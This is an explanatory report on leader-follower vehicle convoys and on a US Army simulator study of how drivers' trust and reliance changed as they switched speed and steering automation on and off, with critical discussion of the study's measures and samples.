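# Sharing control in leader-follower convoys: trust, switching between driver and automation, and taking back control

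## What is a leader-follower convoy, and who can control its vehicles?

A leader-follower convoy is a column of vehicles in which people drive the first vehicle and automated vehicles follow its route at its pace. Armies want such convoys mainly for supply runs. *Delivery of Healthcare Resources Using Autonomous Ground Vehicle Convoy Systems* (Cheung, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2021) quotes the US Army's general definition of a convoy: vehicles with one origin, one destination and "a single commander for the purpose of control". Freight companies are developing truck platoons, which are similar civilian road convoys whose trucks use sensors and radio to keep formation, usually a short distance apart.

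*Ground Vehicle Convoying* (Gage and Pletta, 1987) compared two designs for leader-follower convoys. In the first, automation controlled each following vehicle's speed and spacing while a driver steered. In the second, the following vehicles had no drivers. Gage and Pletta expected the second design to be harder and more expensive to build, but it was the only one that would reduce the number of drivers an army needs.

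Both designs still have supporters. The US Army ran a trial programme called Expedient Leader Follower for several years and began to wind it down in 2023. It turned to commercial suppliers for a successor, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. The Army has since chosen one supplier, Carnegie Robotics, and aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

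### A short journey

Suppose five cargo trucks leave a depot for a forward base. A driver and a truck commander, both soldiers, crew the first. The other four follow under automation, and on this run a soldier sits behind the wheel of each in case of trouble. The lead driver chooses the road, the lane and the speed. The lead truck records its position at regular intervals and radios it to the followers, which each drive through the same points in the same order. In Army Times' *Robot truck convoys?* (2021), an Army project officer compares this to the video game Pac-Man, with the leader dropping electronic pellets, or breadcrumbs, that the followers gobble up.

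Ten kilometres on, a van breaks down in the road just after the lead truck has passed, so the breadcrumb trail now runs through it. The second truck's sensors detect it, and the truck stops. Its driver takes the wheel, steers round the van, rejoins the trail and switches the automation back on. The drivers behind do the same. For a minute or so, each of these drivers has driving authority, meaning the power to determine a vehicle's steering, speed or both at a given moment. The automation has it before and after. If the cabs were empty, someone would have to steer the trucks by remote control or walk back to drive them.

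### How a follower keeps to the path and the gap

*Robotic Follower Experimentation Results* (Jaczkowski, 2003), written for the US Army, gives a detailed public account of breadcrumb following in trials with armoured vehicles at Fort Bliss, New Mexico. The soldier in the lead vehicle chooses a path that avoids serious obstacles. The vehicle transmits that path as a series of waypoints, and the follower drives from one to the next while its own sensors scan for anything that has appeared since the leader passed, such as a vehicle, a civilian or a bomb crater. The work is divided this way so that a person does the hard part, reading the terrain, and the followers can manage with less perception than a robot that had to go first.

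The system's weak point was locating the vehicles accurately. In a first demonstration in 2001, engineers sent the follower only the leader's satellite (GPS) coordinates. A GPS reading could be wrong by as much as 100 metres, and because both vehicles were subject to that error, the follower could end up 200 metres from the leader's true path, too far to benefit from the soldier's careful choice of route. For the 2003 system, the engineers added inertial navigation, which tracks a vehicle's own motion, and a terrain map that the leader built from its sensors. The leader matched this map to stored elevation data to find its position and, when the radio link had capacity, sent the follower a compressed copy. The follower located itself by the same matching.

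On a 15.9 km road loop at about 30 km/h, the follower never strayed more than 0.45 metres sideways from the leader's track. On a 3 km cross-country loop, the largest error was 7 metres, even though the vehicles drove more slowly. These results come from single loops with a system more than twenty years old, so they are weak evidence of how current trucks perform. Sideways error matters more to an army than to a freight company. In GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks*, Alberto Lacaze, whose company Robotic Research supplied the Army's automation, wants every truck to stay within one tire width of the leader's tracks, for instance because someone may have cleared the road of mines.

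The leader does not have to be present when the follower drives. In one Fort Bliss trial, the lead vehicle drove a 15 km course, and six hours later the follower started its engine and repeated the path alone. Lacaze describes cases in which months passed between the two drives. The longer the delay, the more the road may have changed, and the more the follower has to rely on its own sensors.

Besides staying on the path, a follower must control its headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, which engineers measure in metres or in seconds of travel. A 50-metre gap at 40 km/h, one of the settings at Fort Bliss, is a headway of 4.5 seconds. The soldier in charge could set the gap, a top speed and how far the follower was allowed to deviate from the path. In a three-vehicle trial, the software let each follower drive up to 20% faster than the vehicle ahead to close a gap that had grown too wide.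 The column needed about half the course to settle at 100 metres between vehicles. Cheung and colleagues explain that in newer designs the vehicles also exchange data by radio on their motion and intended manoeuvres, so a follower can begin to brake before the gap has visibly shrunk.

The best gap between vehicles depends on the convoy's purpose. The Army wants its trucks hundreds of metres apart so that one attack does not hit several of them, and at that distance the exact spacing hardly matters. Civilian platoons drive close together to save fuel in each other's slipstream. They need fine speed control, because constantly accelerating and braking to hold the gap would burn the fuel that the slipstream saves.

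Automation can drive a truck only if the truck has drive-by-wire, which is electronic control of steering, throttle and brakes. A convoy can automate only some of these. Shephard Media's *US Army demonstrates convoy autonomy* reports that at an Army demonstration in Michigan, throttle and brake control counted as the standard platooning function, and engineers presented steering as an addition.

### Why armies and freight companies want them

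The first military reason for taking drivers out of convoy trucks is to protect them from roadside bombs. Cheung and colleagues cite figures showing that these bombs caused 44% of the roughly 36,000 battlefield casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2005 and 2009. That count is not limited to convoy crews, but supply trucks were a regular target.

Empty cabs also let each crew move more cargo. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes how an Army truck company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, trained with one two-soldier crew leading four unmanned trucks. With two soldiers in each truck, the same convoy would have needed ten people. The Army hoped to reach nine followers per leader in the 2030s. More recently, Breaking Defense reported that a general in charge of Army logistics expected truck companies to raise their sustained throughput by 50%, but no trial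 has yet produced that increase.

The third attraction is rest. A long haul can last 17 hours, Army Times notes, and trucks do not get tired. Johnson and colleagues argue that with automated followers, a unit could run its trucks around the clock and swap crews between missions. They say the aim is not to shrink truck companies, and that soldiers freed from driving would crew the armed escort vehicles, do other work or sleep. Cheung and colleagues, by contrast, count fewer personnel as a financial gain and put the cost of a deployed soldier at $2.1 million a year. An army would save that money only by deploying fewer soldiers, which would leave fewer to crew escort vehicles or rotate between missions.

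Freight companies are interested in convoys mostly to save fuel. Following closely saves an estimated 8 to 12%, depending on the gap between trucks. Cheung and colleagues also list fuel savings as a benefit for armies, which is hard to reconcile with military trucks driving hundreds of metres apart. Government-backed platooning projects in Europe have also aimed to make roads safer and reduce congestion.

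### Who controls what

The lead driver has the widest influence, setting the route and pace for the whole column, but directly controls only the lead truck. The followers copy that truck, and the Army's trial trucks would not stop at a stop sign or make a left turn on their own. A lead driver who crosses a junction through a gap in traffic is therefore also deciding for the followers, which arrive later, when the gap may have closed. The lead driver also cannot steer a single follower around an obstacle that appeared behind the lead truck.

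A driver seated in a follower truck can take over its steering and pedals but cannot decide where the convoy goes. If the lead truck breaks down, a soldier in the next truck can authorise that truck to become the new leader immediately.

Whether followers should carry a driver is still unsettled. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army could save lives with machine autonomy and unmanned ground vehicle (UGV)* (2020), RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined three arrangements: a convoy with no crew, a crewed lead truck with unmanned followers, and a "minimally manned" convoy. In the minimally manned convoy, each follower carries only a driver, as Georgetown Security Studies Review explains. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) recommended this arrangement as an interim step towards unmanned followers. Power Systems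 Design's *Autonomous Vehicle Tech may Improve US Army Convoy Safety* quotes the reasoning, which is that one automated truck stopped by an obstacle it cannot handle leaves the whole convoy exposed. A driver on board can get the truck moving again. However, this arrangement still puts one person at risk in every truck, and that person is not resting.

A remote operator drives a truck from somewhere else, using cameras and a radio link. The operator can steer, accelerate and brake, and can therefore free a stuck follower with nobody in it. This requires a working link, but Bernard Theisen, who headed ground vehicle robotics at an Army research centre, told GPS World that military systems must assume "no comms, no prior data, and no infrastructure". A person still does all of the driving, though it may look like automation from the roadside, and the engineering standard for driving automation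 does not count it as automated driving, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021).

The convoy commander does not drive. This post is separate from that of the truck commander, who sits beside the lead driver, though one soldier might hold both. The convoy commander approves the route and can order changes, which the lead driver usually carries out. Software may also carry them out. SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026) reproduces the Army's June 2026 request to Carnegie Robotics for trucks that can move in formation, be controlled remotely by a soldier, and drive a pre-planned route from waypoints. The convoy commander's approval matters far more when there is no lead driver to correct a bad plan on the road.

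### Levels of automation

Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, to describe how driving is divided between the driver and the automation. Four of the scale's levels are relevant here.

At Level 1 the automation controls speed or steering, and the driver does the rest. Gage and Pletta's cheaper design, with automated spacing and a human at the wheel, would be Level 1. At Level 2 the automation controls both speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control at any time, according to Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of automation*. At Level 3 the automation does all of the driving within certain conditions. The driver may look away, but must promptly begin or resume driving when notified, which SAE International's *Automated driving* calls a request to intervene. At Level 4 the automation needs no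 driver within its set limits and can cope even if a person fails to respond to such a request, according to Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* assigns a level to the function in use at the moment, not to the vehicle. A follower with a supervising driver may run at Level 2 on one stretch of road and with no driving automation on the next, because the driver has switched it off. Unmanned followers are hard to place on this scale. The empty cab suggests Level 4, but a truck that relies on a leader to deal with stop signs does only part of the job that Level 4 describes.

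### Switching, trust and reliance

Toggling means switching driving authority between manual control and automation whenever the operator chooses. A hand-off gives authority to the automation, and a takeover returns it to the person. The driver can start a takeover by taking the wheel, or the automation can start one by issuing a takeover request, which SAE calls a request to intervene.

Whether a driver switches to automation depends on more than trust, so trust can't be inferred from switching alone. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's widely used review of the psychology, defines trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, the observable act of leaving the task to the automation. In this account, beliefs about the automation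 shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do in the current situation, which can change even when the vehicle and equipment stay the same. At Fort Bliss, a driver who expected the follower to stay within half a metre of the leader's track would have been correct on the road but wrong by several metres across country. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the automation's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe poor resolution, in which large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. A driver who trusted the follower about equally on both surfaces would have this problem.

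People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use the term misuse for leaving automation on when it cannot handle the task. In a convoy, a follower's driver might keep the automation engaged as the truck rolls towards a fresh crater that its sensors have missed, because it has coped with everything else that day. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have done the job. For example, a driver might steer by hand for hours along a clear paved road, where the automation would have held the track, and arrive too tired for the difficult last stretch. Lee and See give real cases of both from outside driving. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators refused to work with automated controllers.

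Drivers in a follower may switch the automation off because they distrust it, but they may also trust it and have more confidence in their own driving. A driver who takes the wheel before a stop sign because the truck will not stop for it has calibrated trust. Lee and See add that operators may have no time to engage the automation, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit, as it would on a short stretch between two villages. Drivers can also leave the automation on while trusting it very little, for example when they are busy with the radio during an ambush.

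Parasuraman and Riley found that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, and that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly. A record of when the switch was on or off therefore shows when drivers relied on the automation, but an experimenter has to measure trust separately, for instance by asking the drivers. To judge whether a driver relied on the automation too much or too little, the experimenter also has to know how well the automation could have driven at that moment.

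## What did drivers do when they could switch the automation on and off?

The most detailed record of drivers switching automation on and off in leader-follower driving comes from a US Army experiment in a moving simulator. One person at a time drove behind a lead vehicle and could switch the automation on or off at any moment, while the experimenters recorded who had control and what went wrong. *Paradigm Development for Identifying and Validating Indicators of Trust in Automation* (Drnec and Metcalfe, 2016) describes the experimental design. According to *Analysis of Facial Expressions* (Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues, 2020), the larger aim was to develop measures that could detect changes in a driver's trust as they happened. Switching was one candidate sign of trust. The experiment was not designed to test whether drivers do better when they have a switch, which limits what its results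 can show.

### The simulator and the task

The driver sat in the Ride Motion Simulator, a platform at the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center that can move along three axes and rotate about them. It had a full set of driving controls and three screens. The road was a two-lane closed circuit, and a lap took about 12 minutes. The driver had to stay in lane, keep 5 to 20 metres behind the lead vehicle and avoid hitting anything. At 40 km/h, 20 metres is a headway of 1.8 seconds, so the following distance was closer to that of civilian platooning than to that of a military supply run.

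During the drive, the lead vehicle changed speed, gusts of wind pushed the driver's vehicle sideways, and other traffic appeared. Some pedestrians stood at the roadside, and others walked into the road. The driver had to classify each pedestrian by pressing a button, and a correct press made the figure disappear. The driver had to do this whether or not the automation was on, and the added workload gave the driver a reason to hand off some of the driving.

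Each drive began with 500 points, and the driver could watch the score change on the screen. Drivers lost 2 points for leaving the lane or the permitted gap, 5 for a wrong or missed button press, 50 for colliding with another vehicle and 100 for colliding with a pedestrian. Neubauer and colleagues counted a lane or gap error only if it lasted more than three seconds. Drivers could also earn 100 points for completing the circuit, in equal parts over nine zones, so the highest possible score was 600. The experimenters paid people for taking part and added a reward that depended on the score.

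Everyone first drove a manual lap for practice and as a baseline, and its score did not affect their payment. They then drove four laps with automation available. In two of them the automation could control only speed (SAE Level 1), and in the other two it could control both speed and steering (SAE Level 2). For each type, drivers had one lap with good reliability and one with bad. The bad version held its lane position or its gap less steadily and could be slow to recover after a gust or a change in the leader's speed. Before each lap, the experimenters told drivers which type of automation they had, but not how reliable it was.

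Neubauer and colleagues report that the experimenters also did not tell participants to use the automation in any particular way. They encouraged participants to decide for themselves whether it would help them stay in their lane and keep their distance from the leader.

The team recruited 24 people aged 18 to 65. Neubauer and colleagues analysed the 19 who completed every part of the data collection, and researchers at Arizona State University later reanalysed the records of 16. These samples are small, and the simulation only partly resembled a convoy. It had one follower, whose automation combined lane-keeping with cruise control, as many new cars do, and did not retrace a leader's breadcrumb trail. Drivers lost points and a little money when they made mistakes.

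### Linking switches to the road

Gremillion, Metcalfe and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of trust in autonomy for convoy operations*, looked for features of the simulated environment that coincided with drivers switching the automation on or off. They used those features to estimate how risky each moment was and how well the driver and the automation could each be expected to perform in it. From these estimates, they identified behaviour that might reflect too much or too little trust.

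Suppose the bad automation tends to drift wide on a certain bend, where most people steer well. A driver who leaves it on through that bend, with a pedestrian near the road, may be trusting it too much. But the estimate of how well the automation would have driven is for a type of situation, so it leaves out what the driver knows at that particular moment, such as that the vehicle is starting to drift or that their own attention is slipping.

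Course features had a large influence on when drivers used the automation. Their choices varied with the demands of the road, rather than following from one opinion of the system formed at the start of the lap.

Drivers on public roads do something similar. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) had people commute for six to eight weeks in commercially available cars with Level 2 automation. The researchers advised them to use the automation on the interstate whenever they judged it safe, and they used it more than 70% of the time. They tended to drive manually when conditions became more demanding. There was no convoy and no score on the dashboard, so this preference does not depend on those artificial features of the Army's task.

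### How use changed during a lap

Gremillion and colleagues also found a trend over time. With poorly performing automation, use declined as the lap went on. With better automation it drifted down less, and in some cases it rose. The Arizona State researchers later put numbers on this by calculating each driver's reliance as a running share:

R(t) = (time with the automation on, from the start of the lap to time t) ÷ t

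A value of 0.5 after four minutes means that the automation has been on for two of them. At the end of the lap, the average for all 16 drivers was 0.77 with good speed-only automation and 0.68 with good automation of speed and steering. With the bad versions, it was 0.43 and 0.32. In a 12-minute lap, the highest average is about nine minutes of automation and the lowest is about four. Gremillion and colleagues had found the same ranking of the four laps.

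The average running share rose quickly for about the first 50 seconds in all four laps, when drivers used the bad automation slightly more than the good. They seem to have been willing to try whichever version they were given. Reliance on the bad versions then fell steadily for the rest of the lap. Reliance on good speed-only automation held steady or rose slowly, while reliance on good automation of speed and steering slipped towards the end.

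Bustamante Orellana and Kang (2023) conclude that drivers need about 50 seconds to assess the automation and calibrate their trust. That figure is uncertain because R(t) averages use since the start and so reacts late. It begins to fall only when current use drops below the average so far, so drivers had started switching off before the curve peaked. The delay must also depend on when the first gust or the leader's first change of speed exposed the automation's weakness, so a driver on a quiet stretch of road might learn nothing in 50 seconds.

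Each drive was one lap, so the later minutes were also the later parts of the circuit. If use fell in the tenth minute, the driver might have been losing patience with the automation or might have reached a difficult section. The laps with good and bad automation followed the same course, but use declined steadily only with bad automation, so the road alone cannot explain that decline. The late dip with good automation of speed and steering is harder to interpret, and the last part of the circuit could have caused it.

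In the laps with bad automation, drivers used the speed-only type more than the type that also steered. One possible reason is that drivers who still had to steer had a higher workload and wanted to keep whatever help was available. A simpler possibility is that the type that also steered gave drivers more reasons to switch it off, because it could get the lane position wrong as well as the gap. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two types differed in both the driver's workload and the number of possible faults.

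### Differences between drivers

Drivers differed widely, which the averages don't show. The Arizona State researchers grouped the 16 drivers by their final scores. Two scored below 300 on all five laps, three scored above 400 on all five, and the other eleven fell in between. The table gives the average share of each lap that these groups spent with the automation on.

| Automation available | All 16 drivers | Two low scorers | Eleven middle scorers | Three high scorers |
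|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only, good | 77% | 53% | 79% | 89% |
| Speed and steering, good | 68% | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| Speed only, bad | 43% | 22% | 41% | 65% |
| Speed and steering, bad | 32% | 55% | 31% | 19% |

The high scorers used speed-only automation heavily, even the bad version, and did their own steering when the automation steered badly. The low scorers let the bad steering automation drive for more than half the lap. But they used both speed-only versions less than anyone else, so they didn't simply rely too much on automation. They began as the heaviest users of the bad speed-only version and had become the lightest after about 200 seconds.

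Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of Trust in Automation and Interactive Decision Making*, also compared how the two lowest and two highest scorers switched, by inspecting plots of their drives. The low scorers stayed in one mode, manual or automated, for long periods. The high scorers used the automation in short stretches consistently throughout the lap, which the researchers call tactical use. With good speed-only automation, high scorers had it on for 89% of the lap but interrupted it often.

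As a group, the three high scorers switched more often than the two low scorers, and for shorter stretches, in every automated lap except the one with good steering automation. The differences were statistically significant, but they are based on only five people. Because the researchers chose those five by their scores, the comparison cannot show that frequent switching raised anyone's score. A skilled driver may notice trouble sooner, and so both switch more and crash less. Telling a weaker driver to switch more often might only add to their workload.

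Neubauer and colleagues divided their 19 drivers differently. They used a statistical procedure to form four groups of three to six people, based on age, personality, response to uncertainty, and ratings of trust, stress and workload collected before the automated laps. The oldest and youngest groups both committed more driving violations than the other two, so it is hard to attribute the difference to age. Groups this small could also easily look different in another sample.

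### What happened to lane-keeping, headway and collisions

The score combines all the driving errors into one number. *Performance and Relative Risk Dynamics during Driving Simulation Tasks*, another of the Arizona State analyses, tracks the 16 drivers' average score through each lap. Manual driving scored best for the first 200 seconds. For the rest of the lap, the order from best to worst was good speed-only automation, bad speed-only automation, good automation of speed and steering, manual driving, and bad automation of speed and steering.

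The poor start suggests that drivers lost points while trying the automation to find out whether they had the good or the bad version. This happened again on every automated lap. A soldier who drives the same truck every week would need to test it less often, unless the truck's reliability changes with weather or terrain.

The last place of the bad steering automation is more surprising, because drivers could have left it off and, in principle, done as well as in the manual lap. On average they did worse, even though everyone drove the manual lap first, while still getting used to the simulator and with no money at stake. The three types of automation that beat manual driving may therefore owe some of their lead to practice.

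One collision with a pedestrian carried the same penalty as fifty lane or gap errors, so a few crashes among 16 people could change any of these rankings. An army would also want to know which errors occurred, because a truck that wanders in its lane can lose as many points over 12 minutes as one that hits someone.

The same analysis introduces a measure of the relative risk of using the automation:

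relative risk = points lost with the automation on ÷ (points lost with it off + 1)

The 1 prevents division by zero when a driver has lost no points under manual control. The analysts read a value above 1 as a sign that the driver is more likely to lose points with the automation on and would do better to drive manually. They found higher relative risk with good automation than with bad in the later part of the lap, and concluded that people accept more risk from more reliable automation.

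The measure does not support that conclusion, because it ignores how long each mode was in use. A driver might have the automation on for 80% of a 12-minute lap and lose 8 points in that time, then lose 4 points driving manually for the remaining 20%. The relative risk is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6, which would favour manual driving. Yet the automation lost 0.8 points a minute and the driver 1.7, so the automation was about twice as good. Drivers left the good automation on for longer, which gave it more time to lose points. That could explain the higher relative risk even if drivers accepted no more danger.

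Early in the lap, a single event can also make relative risk jump. The two low scorers had a large spike at around 100 seconds in three of the four automated laps. This may be a sign of overtrust, as the analysts suggest, but in a group of two, one crash is enough to produce a spike. If a driver hits a pedestrian with the automation on before losing any points while driving manually, that driver's relative risk rises immediately to 100.

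### Does switching reveal trust?

Gremillion and colleagues describe their main result as a fall in trust over time when the automation performs poorly, but they observed drivers' use of the automation, not their trust in it. Three members of that team took a more cautious position the same year in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), which argues that a given level of trust does not correspond to any one pattern of use, and that a decision to switch "may or may not be motivated by a change" in trust.

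Their review cites experiments in which people reported high trust but still chose to work manually, and others in which people reported low trust but relied on poor automation anyway. People may also keep using automation they know is faulty. According to the review, most will if the errors are predictable and the error rate is about 30% or less.

Drivers in the simulator also had reasons to switch that had little to do with trust. A driver might take over because a bend is coming up and they enjoy steering, or because following another vehicle for 12 minutes is dull. They might hand off speed control because three pedestrians have appeared and they need to concentrate on the buttons. A driver who sees their visible score falling may press the switch to find out whether that stops the losses, without having formed any view of the automation. Drivers who used the automation in the first 50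 seconds had little basis for trusting it, because they could not yet know which version they had. Drnec and colleagues note that people who meet a new automated system tend to experiment with ways of using it.

Switching still provides some evidence of trust. Drivers did not know in advance how reliable the automation was, but they came to use the bad versions much less over the lap, so they must have noticed something about its behaviour and responded to it. The trust they reported in questionnaires also rose after good automation and fell after bad. Falling trust is a reasonable explanation for why a group of drivers used the automation less over a whole lap, but a much weaker one for why a single driver took over at a particular bend, where the road, the workload and the score were all changing at once.

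Bustamante Orellana and Kang tried to calculate trust from second to second. They treated use of the automation as an observable sign of trust, and estimated trust as a weighted sum of performance, relative risk and reliance. To choose the weights, they trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a driver would have the automation on, and favoured the weights that gave the most accurate predictions. They conclude that this method gives a robust estimate of trust.

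This argument is close to circular. The estimate includes reliance, which is past use of the automation, and the researchers tuned the estimate to predict further use. People who have had the automation on for the last minute will often have it on in the next second, whatever they feel about it. Accurate predictions show that the formula tracks use. To show that it also tracks trust, the researchers would have to compare it with an independent measure, such as what the drivers said. One reason to check is that, for bad speed-only automation, Bustamante Orellana and Kang rank the low scorers as the most trusting group, although those drivers had used it least by the end of the lap.

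An undated essay, *Why the Trust in Autonomy Paradigm Should be Abandonned*, draws the opposite lesson from the mismatch between trust and use. Its author, who led the experimental design for related Army research, argues that a person's trust at any given moment is irrelevant to how well person and machine perform together, and that researchers should study the decision to switch. This makes some sense for a convoy, because a commander needs to know whether a driver will take over before the truck reaches the crater, and the driver's attitude matters only so far as it affects that. But calling trust irrelevant goes too far. If trust is one of several influences on the decision, measuring it should help to explain the decision, even if it cannot do so alone. Trust also matters for choosing a remedy, since drivers who take over out of distrust, unlike those who take over out of boredom, may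 need better information about the automation.

### What the experiment can compare

The comparison between good and bad reliability is the strongest because the same people drove both versions, chose freely each time whether to use the automation, and did not know beforehand which version they had. The finding that drivers used reliable automation more is well supported for this task, but not for soldiers in moving trucks. The comparison between the two types of automation is weaker because drivers knew the type before they set off and may already have had opinions about it.

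Comparing periods with the automation on and off within a lap is much riskier, because the drivers chose when to use it. If they switch it on for easy stretches and off for hard ones, the automation will appear to drive better than they do, even if it is no better on the same piece of road. Cooper and colleagues had this problem on public roads, where their drivers tended to use automation when little was happening, which is also when people get tired. Comparing only the automated and manual stretches might have led them to conclude that automation causes fatigue. To avoid this, they told each driver to drive without the automation one day a week. They found that fatigue was not significantly higher when the automation was in use than on those days.

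The Army's manual lap resembles those automation-free days, but it was a single lap and always came first. Cooper and colleagues repeated their control condition every week on the same commute, so it was less confounded with practice. Both designs compare people who have optional automation with people who have none.

Neither study can isolate the effect of letting drivers switch the automation on and off. Neubauer and colleagues describe one manual condition and four in which the driver could choose, and the Arizona State researchers worked with the same five. Isolating the effect would also require drivers who had the same automation on the same road but no say in when it was on. When drivers scored better with good speed-only automation than by hand, the automation itself may have accounted for all of the improvement. Scores might have been even higher, or much lower, if nobody had been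 able to switch it off.

Extra laps could have helped to settle this. In some, the automation would stay on throughout. In others, it would switch on and off at the points a previous driver had chosen, so the new driver would get the same automation in the same places without making the decisions. If drivers who made their own choices did better than drivers who were given someone else's, the benefit would have to come from matching the switches to their own abilities and to what they saw ahead.

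## Did drivers' trust follow the automation's reliability?

On average, drivers' reported trust did follow the automation's reliability. Among the 19 drivers whom Neubauer and colleagues analysed, trust ratings rose after laps with good automation and fell after laps with bad automation. The ratings measure trust separately, which a record of switching alone does not. The researchers also filmed the drivers' faces, hoping to detect trust without asking about it, and sorted the drivers into types that might need different kinds of help. The evidence for both ideas is much weaker.

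### How drivers rated trust, workload and stress

Drivers filled in two trust questionnaires. One was a four-item version of a scale that Muir and Moray (1996) used with people running a simulated industrial process. According to *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025), Muir and Moray expected trust in automation to grow as trust between people does. Operators would first find the automation predictable, then learn to depend on it, and finally have faith in its future behaviour. Their experiment suggested the opposite order, with faith coming first.

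The other questionnaire, the Checklist for Trust in Automation, has 12 statements, some expressing trust and others distrust, such as being wary of the system. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute about whether distrust is a separate attitude or just low trust. The dispute matters little here because the two questionnaires gave similar patterns.

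The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. They measured stress with a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark how stressed they feel. They compared each driver's ratings with that driver's baseline, so the results describe changes in trust, workload and stress.

A rating given after a 12-minute lap depends on the driver's memory and reduces the whole lap to one answer. A driver whose trust fell sharply on one bend and then recovered might give the same rating as one whose trust never changed.

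### What the ratings showed

Reliability had a statistically significant effect on trust on both questionnaires. The chi-square value was 9.37 for the Muir and Moray scale (p = 0.002) and 7.08 for the Checklist (p = 0.008). Chi-square measures how much worse a statistical model fits the ratings when it ignores reliability. For a comparison of two conditions, a value above 3.84 passes the usual 5% threshold. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if reliability made no difference, and neither it nor chi-square measures how much trust changed.

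Reliability had a borderline effect on workload (chi-square = 2.91, p = 0.09). Workload tended to fall with good automation and rise with bad automation, but the changes were small. One reason may be that drivers could switch bad automation off, which returned them to roughly the conditions of the manual baseline lap. Reliability did not significantly predict stress.

The comparison between good and bad automation is the strongest part of the experiment, so the trust result is fairly convincing. But it shows only that trust moved in the right direction. A driver who rates the good automation 6 out of 7 and the bad automation 5 has noticed the difference, but may still have what Lee and See call poor resolution. To test calibration properly, the researchers would have needed several levels of reliability and a way to compare each trust rating with how well the automation drove.

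Drivers also controlled how much of the automation they saw. A driver who switched it off after two minutes based their rating on those two minutes and had little chance to discover that it worked well elsewhere. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met rather than by time or distance. By that standard, two drivers who completed the same lap could have very different amounts of experience.

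### Four groups of drivers

Neubauer and colleagues sorted the drivers into groups using mixture modelling, which treats a sample as a mix of several groups of people, each with its own typical scores. They fitted models with different numbers of groups and chose the one that best balanced accuracy against complexity. That model had four groups, and the table labels each by a prominent feature.

| Group | Drivers | Distinguishing scores | Change in trust | Change in stress or workload |
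|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 6 | Extraverted, open to experience, keen on change, low neuroticism | Higher with good automation, less negative response to bad | No significant change in stress |
| Anxious | 6 | Average on most scores, but the most emotional about uncertainty | Strong fall with bad automation, especially when it also steered | Stress rose with any automation; workload rose when bad automation also steered |
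| Agreeable | 3 | High agreeableness, very low conscientiousness | Higher with good automation, lower when bad automation also steered | Stress generally fell with automation |
| Youngest | 4 | Highest neuroticism, least desire for change | Fell with bad automation | No significant change in stress |

On the Muir and Moray scale, the groups differed significantly in how their trust responded to reliability (p = 0.013), but the difference was not quite significant on the Checklist (p = 0.064). On both questionnaires, they also differed in how they responded to the type of automation (speed only, or speed and steering). Group membership was the only significant predictor of changes in stress (p = 0.022).

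Grouping drivers is practical because engineers can rarely design a separate display or training course for every driver, but they could design one for each of four groups. An average across all drivers can also mislead, because if automation calms some and alarms others, the average change in stress could be close to zero.

Nineteen people are far too few to establish four types. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, tested how well common methods recovered known subgroups in simulated data. They recommend 20 to 30 people per expected subgroup, which would mean 80 to 120 drivers for four groups. They also advise using these methods only when the subgroups are likely to be widely separated, whereas most personality traits vary gradually. Neubauer and colleagues did choose a suitable technique, since Dalmaijer and colleagues favour mixture modelling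 over methods that force each person into one group, but the agreeable group still has only three members.

Another problem is that the researchers grouped people partly by their baseline ratings of trust, stress and workload, then compared the groups on changes from those same ratings. People who happen to give an unusually high stress rating one time will tend to give a lower one the next, whatever the automation does. If several of them are in the same group, the automation will appear to have calmed them.

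The descriptions of the groups are also flexible. The agreeable group scored extremely low on a measure called cognitive uncertainty and the youngest group scored highest, yet Neubauer and colleagues interpret both results as signs of a preference for predictability. If opposite scores can support the same description, it is hard to use that description to predict anything about a new driver.

### Could the drivers' faces show their trust?

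Unlike a questionnaire, a camera can record a driver continuously without interrupting the drive. Neubauer and colleagues used a webcam and OpenFace, a free program that estimates facial muscle movements in each video frame. OpenFace follows the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each movement, called an action unit, a number. *More than just smiling* explains that human coders originally did this work by eye, but researchers increasingly automate it.

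Neubauer and colleagues then combined action units into expressions and analysed happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and contempt. For happiness, they used unit 6, which raises the cheeks, and unit 12, which pulls up the corners of the lips. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, such combinations draw on the theory that each basic emotion has its own characteristic display.

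The drivers' average facial expression showed no significant trend across driving conditions, so it did not distinguish good automation from bad, although their questionnaire answers did.

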